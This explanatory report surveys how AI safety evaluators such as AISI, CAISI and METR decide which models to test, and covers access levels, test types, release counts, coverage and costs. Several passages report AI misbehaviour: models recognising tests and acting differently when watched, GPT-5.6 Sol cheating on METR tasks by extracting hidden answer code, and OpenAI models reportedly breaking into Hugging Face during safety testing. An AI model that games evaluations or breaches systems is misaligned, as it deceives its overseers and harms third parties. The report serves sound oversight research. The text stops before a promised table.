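# How safety evaluators choose which AI models to test when they cannot test them all

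## What safety evaluators do and what counts as a model release

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, behaves harmfully, or has safeguards that work. Most evaluations cover general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. An evaluator might test whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether it could break into a company's network on its own. If the results are worrying, the developer can delay the release or make the model refuse certain requests from the public, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

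Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI safety. Developers release new models, updates and spin-offs faster than these organisations can test them. Evaluators therefore have to decide which models to test, how thoroughly to test them and how often to repeat the tests.

### Who runs the tests, and what they can see

Much of the testing happens inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Developers have the most access to their models, since they hold the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), know what data went in, and can test versions during training as well as the final one. But they lack independence, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*,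 describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

The developer of a closed model decides what outsiders can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts that access by depth. An evaluator with black-box access can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and may include permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own data). White-box access covers all the internals. Brundage and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box", for material around the model such as training data, source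 code and company documents.

Depth of access matters because a refusal and an inability can look the same. If a public chatbot gives a useless answer to a question about pathogens, the tester cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. Developers can remove that doubt by giving testers a "helpful-only" copy, which has not been trained to refuse, but they seldom do. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and that a select few had early or privileged access.

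The best-known government evaluators are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). State evaluators can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack, and some developers have agreed to let both institutes test models before release. In an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) stressed that it was not a regulator and was not responsible for a company's decision to release a model.

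Some non-profits have had comparable or better access. METR, a US group that studies how well AI systems work autonomously, began a pilot in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company gave it access to the company's most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought, and private information about how the company used and monitored them. NPR reported that METR takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, because it needs unreleased models and free computing. Other non-profits specialise; SecureBio, for instance, tests biological abilities.

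Commercial testers work under contract, so how much they can see of a model depends on the client. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) lists the defence contractor Booz Allen among many companies that evaluate AI systems for clients. In September 2026, the consulting firm Accenture agreed to embed evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other firms, which makes it harder to regard Accenture as an independent evaluator.

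Academics mostly have to work with public products. The main exception is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A university laboratory with enough hardware has white-box access to such a model from the day it is released, but cannot see the training data.

The case for deeper access has grown stronger as models have become better at recognising tests. If a model behaves well because a prompt looks like a test, evaluators learn little about how it behaves elsewhere, and its chain of thought may not show that it recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026), a third-party evaluator, argued in May that outsiders now need white-box access to detect and counter this.

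### Four kinds of test

The kind of test that takes the least work to run is an automated question set, in which the evaluator gives the model a fixed list of questions and software marks the answers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses many open-ended questions, so a second language model marks the answers using a rubric written by subject experts, and human scores are used to calibrate it. In one early exercise, AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Once a question set exists, running it on another model takes little work. The weakness is that answering set questions doesn't resemble how someone planning an attack would use a model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns against making strong claims based on automated results alone.

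Agent tasks test what a model can do rather than what it can tell someone. The evaluator gives the model "scaffolding", software that lets it use tools, run commands and recover from errors, and then sets it a goal that takes many steps. In a common format, the capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is automatic because the agent either finds the text or doesn't. Partial successes can also be informative. In a demonstration that METR and AISI prepared for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, an agent was told to steal a student's login details. It researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. Better tools or prompts might have got it past that step. Evaluators call the search for such improvements elicitation, and a low score after little elicitation is weak evidence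 that a model is harmless.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to produce something dangerous. Experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) sometimes follow a scenario with defined steps, such as a particular crime, and sometimes start from a loose goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can help them get. Experts can follow up on suspicious answers, which a question set doesn't allow. But their time is expensive, so red-teaming covers less ground than automated testing, and AISI notes that each scenario usually gets only one attempt.

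Human uplift studies are the most direct test of the actual worry, because they measure whether people do better at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with a model than without it. They are usually controlled trials. AISI commissioned one from the research institute RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. In biology, AISI has found that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI than with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This finding is about written protocols, and carrying one out takes laboratory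 skills that a protocol does not supply. Some studies take place entirely on a computer. One of these, Zhang and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that models helped novices substantially.

No evaluator could run a trial like RAND's on every model. AISI uses uplift studies partly to learn what level of ability should cause concern, so that it can then use cheaper automated tests to check whether models reach that level.

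### Why "one model" is not a fixed unit

Evaluators may not have a single model to test, because one name can cover several models. DeepSeek V4, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a family, meaning a group of models that share a name and an origin. A release is the point at which people outside the company can get a model. V4's first release was on 23 April 2026, the date NVIDIA (2026) gives for V4 Pro's appearance on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

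The family has two sizes, Pro and Flash, which DeepSeek lists at 1.6 trillion and 285 billion parameters. Each has three reasoning settings (Non-think, Think High and Think Max), which control how much the model "thinks" before it answers. The April models were a preview, and DeepSeek later issued a finished version of Pro labeled 0813. Its reasoning settings are now called low, high and max, and DeepSeek recommends a different sampling setting for it, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, vLLM's guide to running the model. SemiAnalysis separately lists an experimental copy of Flash that accepts images.

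So Pro alone gives an evaluator six configurations, two dated versions with three settings each, and Flash adds at least three more. These configurations are not interchangeable. Unless marked otherwise, the official scores that SemiAnalysis collects come from Pro at maximum reasoning, the most flattering choice, so they are a poor guide to Flash with reasoning off. Small technical choices matter too. vLLM warns that at Think Max the model needs room for at least 393,216 tokens (word fragments), or its output may be cut short. An evaluator who missed this warning could mistake a truncated answer for a lack of ability.

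DeepSeek or anyone else may also make variants, which are modified copies of a model. V4's permissive MIT licence lets outsiders compress it for cheaper hardware, retrain it for a special purpose or train its refusals away. The scale is easier to see in Alibaba's Qwen, an older and more popular family. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 more added every day in the first seven months of 2026. Many of these are presumably trivial repackagings, but nobody can tell which from their names.

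Closed models are no more stable, since only the provider knows what is running behind the interface. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes swap in a compressed or weaker model at busy times without telling anyone, and that updates during an evaluation have invalidated results already collected.

Coverage is the share of a stated set of models that has received a stated kind of evaluation, and it depends on the unit being counted. Suppose an evaluator tests only the finished Pro at maximum reasoning. Coverage of DeepSeek V4 is then complete if the unit is the family, at most one in nine if the unit is the configuration, and close to zero if every outside variant is also counted.

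### Too few tests, and too few people to run them

People often confuse the complaint that good tests for AI models do not exist with the complaint that evaluators cannot run the tests they have on all the models that might need them.

Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (November 2024) gave the complaint about missing tests its name. Companies and governments had begun to base large decisions on evaluation results, and Apollo warned that these decisions could require more and better tests than were available. Existing tests covered only a handful of scenarios for any given danger, and a single good suite could take a small research team months to build. Even carefully built tests could be flawed. SWE-bench, a widely used set of 2,294 real programming problems, contained many that were underspecified or impossible, and skilled engineers had to check each problem by hand to produce a repaired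 edition.

Evaluators have to choose among models because of a separate problem, the capacity gap. Even if a trustworthy test existed for every danger, as Apollo wishes, somebody would still have to get access to each new model, set up the tools, investigate odd results and write up the findings, and there would still be more models than people able to do this work. Unlimited staff would let evaluators score every model, but the scores would mean very little if the tests were poor.

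The lack of tests makes the lack of capacity worse, mainly because the same small group of specialists both builds and runs the tests. Time they spend designing new tests is unavailable for examining models. Apollo Research suggested that running tests takes perhaps 10% of the total effort of evaluation and that building them takes most of the rest. This was an illustration, not a measurement, and the share spent on running tests may well have risen since, as longer agent tasks use more computing.

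Tests also become less useful as models improve, and money spent replacing them can't be spent on testing more models. LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview was scoring 75% on its section about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. When most new models score near the top, a cheap question set no longer separates the worrying ones from the rest, and evaluators fall back on red-teaming, which is slower and costs more. Harder automated tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, received a request for a tougher version of a popular hacking test, built on serious software flaws that nobody had published. A single flaw of that kind can cost $50,000 to $100,000, Canal said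 in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

If a quick automated check reliably predicted what a long expert examination would find, evaluators could screen many models and reserve their experts for a few. The AI Security Institute lists as an open scientific question how far such checks can replace expert examination.

In February 2024, three months after its launch, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) had about two dozen researchers. It wrote that it "does not currently have the capacity to undertake evaluations of all released models" and would choose which models to test by their estimated risk.

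## How many models are released and how many are tested

There is no official register of AI releases. Counts of the models released in 2025 include 84, 95 and many thousands, depending on who counted and what they counted as a model. The number of models that outsiders tested is just as hard to determine, because the main evaluators publish different kinds of totals.

### Counting releases

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, selects by hand those it considers notable. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, having historical significance or attracting many citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses this database and counts 119 notable models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) made 42 of the 95 models for 2025. Anthropic made seven, and universities working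 without a company made one.

The database both overcounts and undercounts the candidates for safety testing. It includes some models that developers have kept private or shared only with selected partners. It also leaves out any model that Epoch's staff thought unremarkable, though such a model can still be dangerous if someone has trained away its refusals. Stanford HAI itself warns that the database is not a census.

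Epoch keeps another count, based only on size, of models whose training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Training at that scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, a low bar for a large company. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* charts the count from 2019 to early March 2026. Epoch doesn't have to judge which models are important for this count, but it needs to know how much computing went into each one. Several of the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now come without the figures needed to work that out, so Epoch has to estimate. It keeps a separate table of models that plausibly pass the threshold but lack confirmation. The chart also divides models by domain, such as language, vision or biology, and one model can appear under several, so adding up the domains for a year would count some models more than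 once.

Another approach is to list the models that the best-known developers release. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) does this for language models from ten major laboratories, using a public list called the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker. The tracker lists 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 55 in the first seven months of 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 17.4 days in 2023 to 4.3 days in 2025. The tracker leaves out fine-tuned copies, research versions, image, audio and video models, and anything uploaded by the wider community.

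Keenable generated its report automatically and does not check such reports. The list may also omit minor releases from earlier years, which would make the rise look steeper than it was. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact totals.

Counts that include copies made by other people are far larger. Stanford HAI found that uploads to Hugging Face had tripled since 2023. At the rate Constellation Research reported for 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family alone gained about twice as many copies each day as the number of notable models Epoch found in all of 2025.

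### Why one count fell while another rose

Between 2023 and 2025, Epoch's count of notable models fell by a fifth and the tracker's count of launches quadrupled.

Some of the decline is due to timing. Stanford HAI took its figures from Epoch's database on 12 February 2026, six weeks after 2025 ended, and Epoch keeps adding models to past years. A model that qualifies through citations needs time to collect them. Late additions could easily erase the small drop from 98 to 95. They are a weaker explanation for the earlier drop from 119 to 98, because Epoch had already had more than a year to add models from 2024.

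The larger reason is probably that Epoch selects models for their achievements, while the tracker lists launches. If a company releases an improved version every few weeks, the tracker lists each one, whether or not it outperforms other models. Only 27 of the 223 releases that Keenable drew from the tracker, going back to 2018, took the outright lead on the benchmark index it used. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, has 32 entries in the tracker, yet Stanford HAI credits all of France with one notable model in 2025.

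The number of launches is a closer measure of safety evaluators' workload. Someone has to decide whether to test each new version, and even a version that sets no records may have lost a safeguard or gained a dangerous ability. The tracker's total is a minimum because it omits every developer outside the ten.

### Counting tests

*Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, November 2024) reported that Britain's AISI had evaluated 16 models. By December 2025 the total was more than 30, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). The institute therefore added at least 15 models in its second year, about as many as in its first or possibly more, while annual releases from the ten laboratories on the tracker rose from 55 to 84. AISI has continued testing but does not appear to have published a newer total.

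This total can include models that were tested in very different ways. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists six kinds of method, from automated question sets to human uplift studies, and notes that AISI does not use every method in every domain. The total might therefore count a model that answered a few question sets the same as one that experts attacked at length. Outsiders cannot easily check, since AISI keeps some results private. Ilott and Leung said this is because the results often contain sensitive material.

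The American centre, CAISI, counts evaluations instead. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40, some of them on unreleased models. According to the announcement, CAISI's agreements with developers cover testing both before and after release. A model tested at both stages could count twice.

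A newer American total may be slow to appear. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. On the centre's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the newest assessment listed is of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

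METR publishes enough detail for outsiders to count the models it tests. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model is likely to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has entries for 13 named models in 2025, plus an unspecified number of "Qwen models". Between January and 8 May 2026, METR added seven more and made a second entry for one it had already listed. It also named three recent models that had no time horizon (Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) and warned that, with limited capacity, it may skip some releases altogether. The log understates METR's work in 2026, because METR published further measurements of public models that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,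 2026).

The count is different for METR's written evaluation reports. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of them: one from 2023, three from 2024, nine from 2025 and two from 2026, the latest in September. Some reports cover two models, and some models, such as Grok 4, have a time horizon but no report. METR also ran two broader risk assessment exercises in 2026, including the pilot with four AI companies that began in February, so the fall from nine reports to two does not necessarily mean that it was testing less.

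Totals for the whole field are much bigger. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) identified 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, or more than ten a month. Together, the reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

Developers' own tests are even more numerous, at least in the documents they publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports companies issue with their models, and found 519 evaluations, 68% of them internal. The rest average about two outside evaluations per card, and the same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards. A model that no outsider has examined may still have been tested a good deal by its developer.

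### Why dividing tests by releases misleads

The table gives a rough estimate of coverage by dividing the number of tests by the number of releases, using the closest periods available.

| Tests (numerator) | Period | Releases (denominator) | Period | Tests divided by releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaumont: more than 30 models tested by AISI | Nov 2023 to Dec 2025 | Keenable: 139 launches | 2024 and 2025 | at least 22% |
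| METR: 13 named models with time horizons | 2025 | Keenable: 84 launches | 2025 | 15% |
| METR: the same 13 models | 2025 | Stanford HAI: 95 notable models | 2025 | 14% |
| NIST: more than 40 evaluations by CAISI | Up to May 2026, with no start date given | No matching count | None | Not possible |
| Belfer Center: 449 reports | Mar 2023 to Aug 2026 | Keenable: 215 launches | Jan 2023 to July 2026 | 209% |

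The figures range from 14% to 209%, but none of them measures coverage, because nobody started with a list of released models and marked which ones had received a particular test.

The 209% is the easiest to explain because it counts reports, not models, and ten groups can write about the same chatbot while none examines its competitor. Evaluations also vary widely in size. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran a set of 600 chemistry questions on roughly 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. AISI had tested about as many models in its first two years, but Scale's questions covered only one subject, so the similar model counts do not mean the two did similar amounts of work.

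At the other extreme, METR (2026) tested a single model, Claude Opus 5.5, on five tasks over ten business days to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend). In a tally of tested models, Opus 5.5 would count as tested for research ability, though METR called the work preliminary. The work provides little evidence about most other risks.

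Evaluators sometimes test a model without getting a usable score. METR (2026) began measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol belongs in a count of models evaluated, but not every model in such a count has a reliable score.

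The counts of tested models may also include models that are missing from the counts of releases. CAISI's total includes models that the public had never seen, which appear in no list of releases. AISI's trends report covers models from as far back as 2022, so some of its 30 models may predate all 139 launches. If so, 22% overestimates the share of new models that AISI tested.

Evaluators sometimes test the same models. Ilott and Leung describe several joint exercises between the British and American institutes in AISI's first year. More recently, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Adding the two institutes' totals together would count that model twice. The 15 evaluation reports METR lists cover models from only four developers. Twelve of the reports involved a partnership with the developer, and all of those were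 about models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three were about Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

The numbers differ enough between developers that a breakdown is more informative than a single percentage. In 2025 METR added five OpenAI models to its log, while Epoch considered 19 OpenAI models notable. METR added four of Anthropic's models, against Epoch's seven, and none of Google's, against Epoch's 12. It added Google's Gemini 3 Pro only in February 2026. The two lists are not matched, and the log is only one record of METR's work, but differences this large are hard to attribute to counting rules.

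A very rough estimate for 2025 assumes that AISI tested about 15 models that year and METR measured 13. Together they would have examined from 15 different models (if AISI tested all of METR's) to 28 (if there was no overlap). That is between about a sixth and a third of the tracker's 84 launches, before adding CAISI, whose yearly figures are not public. The range could be too low, because AISI may have tested more than 15 models, or too high, because some of the models came out before 2025. It still suggests that most launches by the largest developers were not tested by either organisation. The share tested was probably lower for developers outside the ten.

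### Coverage also varies by risk

Even a complete list of tested models would not show what evaluators tested them for. The best evidence on this comes from a different part of the field, the study of social impacts such as bias and pollution. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared what developers report about their own models with what others report later.

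The researchers collected 186 reports that developers had published when they released a model. They also collected 248 sources from after release, including research papers and leaderboards. Of these, 211 were entirely the work of third parties, 17 were entirely the developer's own, and in 20 a developer had tested its own model alongside other companies' models. They then scored how well each report covered seven kinds of social impact, on a scale from 0 to 3:

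- 0 if the report contained no evaluation.
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
- 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method.
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context.

Two people independently scored a subset of 390 items to check how closely they agreed. To learn why developers report what they do, the team also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models.

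First-party reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. The gap is real, but the method exaggerates it. A developer that doesn't mention privacy scores zero for privacy. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for each kind of impact by name, so the privacy search would mostly have left out papers that didn't evaluate privacy. The comparison is good evidence that third parties explain their social-impact tests in more detail than developers do, but it doesn't measure what share of models they test.

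The scores for individual categories are more useful here. The overall figures below are the study's quarterly averages for release reports, weighted by the number of models in each quarter. The last column gives the highest average among the 16 developers in the study's main comparison.

| Social impact | Average in 186 release reports | Highest developer average |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | Google, 2.0 |
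| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 | BigScience, 2.33 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | Google, 2.0 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | Meta, 2.75 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | TII, 1.5 |
| Privacy and data protection | 0.28 | Google, 1.27 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.12 | Google and Cohere, 0.67 |

Every category averages below 1, the score for a vague mention. Only about 8% of the release reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, and third parties barely covered the subject either. Outsiders can't do much to fill this gap because the companies hold the evidence. A university can test a chatbot for stereotypes, but it can't find out what the developer paid its labellers unless the developer tells it.

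A developer can also score well on one risk and badly on another. Meta averaged 2.75 for environmental costs and 0.5 for privacy. Anthropic averaged 1.33 for sensitive content and zero for environmental costs. Checking only whether these companies published evaluations would miss these differences, because both did.

Coverage does not necessarily improve as the field matures. The average score for environmental costs was 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, with only four models in the sample, and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, with 11. Environmental reporting had been normal a few years earlier, so developers evidently knew how to do it. Meta reported in detail on bias for OPT and its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. One interviewee from a company said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that firms left it out to avoid looking bad. Another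 said evaluations often happened only if they helped get a product adopted, affected business results or regulation required them. These motives are consistent with the scores, but ten interviews are too few to show how common they are.

The scores reflect what developers published, so a company that ran careful privacy tests but didn't publish them would still get a zero. Reuel and colleagues judged whether a reader could find out what the tests were, not whether the tests were any good.

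The study doesn't cover the dangers that AISI, CAISI and METR mainly work on. The researchers looked at available reports from AISI, METR and Apollo Research but excluded them because they dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. The study's scores therefore can't be used to estimate how many models have been tested for help with weapons or hacking. AISI's total of more than 30 likewise can't be used to estimate how many models have been independently checked for bias. Coverage needs a separate figure for each kind of risk, because a model with many published evaluations may have none for the risk a reader cares about.

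Third parties also paid more attention to the social impacts of popular models. American models received the most attention, followed by Chinese models. Reuel and colleagues think this is mainly because those models are the most widely used, though they had little reliable usage data to test this. Their sample also favors well-known models, because they took many candidates from leaderboards and existing trackers, where such models are easier to find. They still concluded that whole categories of less prominent models get too little scrutiny.

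## What one evaluation takes in time, staff and computing

Most models launch without an outside test, partly because even a routine evaluation takes skilled people a week or more. The best-documented example is METR's measurement of time horizons. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the software tasks in a collection, to measure how long they take a skilled human. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

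### From first access to a published number

METR begins by getting access to the model and finding out how it behaves. With an unreleased model, this means setting up controls on who can use it and debugging an unfamiliar interface. The developer can make this easier. METR (2026) reports that for the June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a setup guide for outside assessors.

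METR needs no permission to test an open-weight model, but it has to decide whose computers to run the model on. It looks for a hosting company that runs the model correctly and reliably and keeps none of the data. METR insists on the last condition because some of its tasks are private, and a leaked task could end up in a later model's training data.

METR then does elicitation on a small "dev set" of tasks, which it keeps separate from the tasks that count toward the result. Staff choose the scaffold and adjust it until the model stops failing for reasons unrelated to its ability. The choice can change the result. In January 2026 METR switched from its own evaluation software to Inspect, which AISI built, and ran five models on the same tasks under both. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes under the old software and 78 minutes under the new. Those estimates have wide, overlapping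 error ranges, but a task-by-task comparison confirmed that o3 and one other model did significantly better with the old setup.

In the main runs, which come next, the model attempts each task six times, starting afresh each time, until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens. METR puts the total at about 1,000 runs, fewer than the 1,368 that six attempts at all 228 tasks in its January suite would require. The runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because its infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. In the January revision, METR changed 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

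After the runs finish, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens to complete its work and whether it cheated. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide their scores before METR calculates a time horizon.

This review can determine the result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got a time horizon of 11.3 hours by its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. Counting the runs with cheating as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, and faster computers would not have helped it choose between them.

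The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Computers can do the 1,000 runs in parallel, but the human steps mostly have to happen in order. Staff can't start the main runs until they have chosen a scaffold, can't restart a broken run until someone has found the fault, and can't finish the review until the runs are complete. METR is working to speed up the process.

Other kinds of assessment take longer. METR's *Updates* describes two projects in 2026 that tested how well AI companies monitor their own agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's system, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Four METR researchers also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, or 44 weeks of staff time in total, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is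 increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Why longer tasks cost more

Computing costs vary too much for an average to be very useful. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents on standard tests, spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine tests, or roughly $4,400 per model and less than $2 per run, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face. But a single pass through one of the nine tests, GAIA, cost from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and its setup. PaperBench, a separate test in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per evaluation, including $1,320 for another model to do the grading.

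These prices cover one attempt at each task, but agents perform inconsistently from one attempt to the next. On one widely used test, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when only tasks it completes on all eight attempts are counted. Running the leaderboard's full set of evaluations eight times would cost about $320,000.

Longer tasks also need more computing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared how long 289 software and hacking tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. The tokens needed grow roughly as a power law of task length, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the length multiplies the tokens by about 1.6 to 2. AISI also gives round numbers of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the exponent allows,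 so they are best read as rough magnitudes. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has so far checked it only in software and cybersecurity.

Even so, the costs can get large. At the $15 per million input tokens that the Hugging Face article lists for Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, a billion tokens would cost $15,000. Six attempts at a week-long task, at a billion tokens each, would cost $90,000 before any discount for reusing text the model had already processed. The same six attempts would cost $600 at the price of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, also an older model. In one test, METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model and let each spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

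An evaluator can save money by capping the number of tokens a model uses, but this can make the model look weaker. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. On AISI's narrower hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' estimated time horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours (at an 80% chance of success, not METR's usual 50%). On a set of healthcare questions, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its normal budget. But for long agent tasks, an evaluator who spreads a fixed budget over more models will tend to underestimate all of them, especially the newest, which gain most from extra computing.

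### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026 Axios reported that some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios gave no figures for how common this was. METR's procedure doesn't fit into a few days. A tester with so little time can finish after the model is public, or do fewer runs and less review and get a less reliable answer.

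Testers also told Axios that they often had to share a single connection to the model with other evaluators and quickly hit its usage limits. That makes the estimate of one day for 1,000 runs less reliable, because it assumes that many of them happen at once. If a limit allowed only a tenth of the necessary traffic, the runs would take ten days. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the testing windows were short and the connections limited because companies grant access voluntarily.

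The other pressure was the cost of making tests hard enough. A tougher hacking test would need unpublished software flaws, and Chris Canal of EquiStamp said that the Russian and North Korean governments drive up the price by bidding for the same ones. Canal quoted $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, so a modest set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing. One AI company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but it would also give a capable hacking model access to real systems. A week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face on their own during safety testing.

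### Staff and budgets

METR is small for its influence. In April 2026, the Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person non-profit that relied mainly on private philanthropy. By August, METR had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. It also earns a little from a contract to advise the European Commission's AI Office.

METR doesn't pay for all of its computing, so its budget understates what its work costs. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. An evaluator without such relationships would have to pay the public price for the same runs.

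Epoch AI, which tests models as well as counting them, publishes the larger donations it receives. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $600,000 for computing in July 2026 and $22.7 million in general support that October, both from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The computing grant would pay for 15 single passes of the agent leaderboard's exercise, or fewer than two exercises of eight passes each.

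Only some of METR's staff can be testing new models at any one time. Between March and June 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR also published its first risk report on four AI companies, reviewed companies' own risk assessments, surveyed how far AI was automating research, and released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations. METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are a more promising way to judge the risk from misaligned models than testing each model when it launches. If METR is right, some of the time it diverts from testing individual models is well spent, but those models still go untested.

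### How many teams would it take?

A simple formula gives the coverage that a given number of teams could achieve:

coverage = min(1, 52c / (wN))

Here *c* is the number of teams working in parallel, *w* is the number of weeks one evaluation takes, and *N* is the number of models released in a year. Each team can complete 52/*w* evaluations a year, so *c* teams can complete 52*c*/*w*. Dividing by *N* gives the share of models tested, and the "min" caps that share at 100%.

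Suppose one team takes two weeks per evaluation and wants to test all 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. It could test 26 of them in a year, or 27%. Four teams could complete 104 evaluations a year, which in theory is enough for every model. The table uses hypothetical organisations to show how the share of models tested changes with the assumptions.

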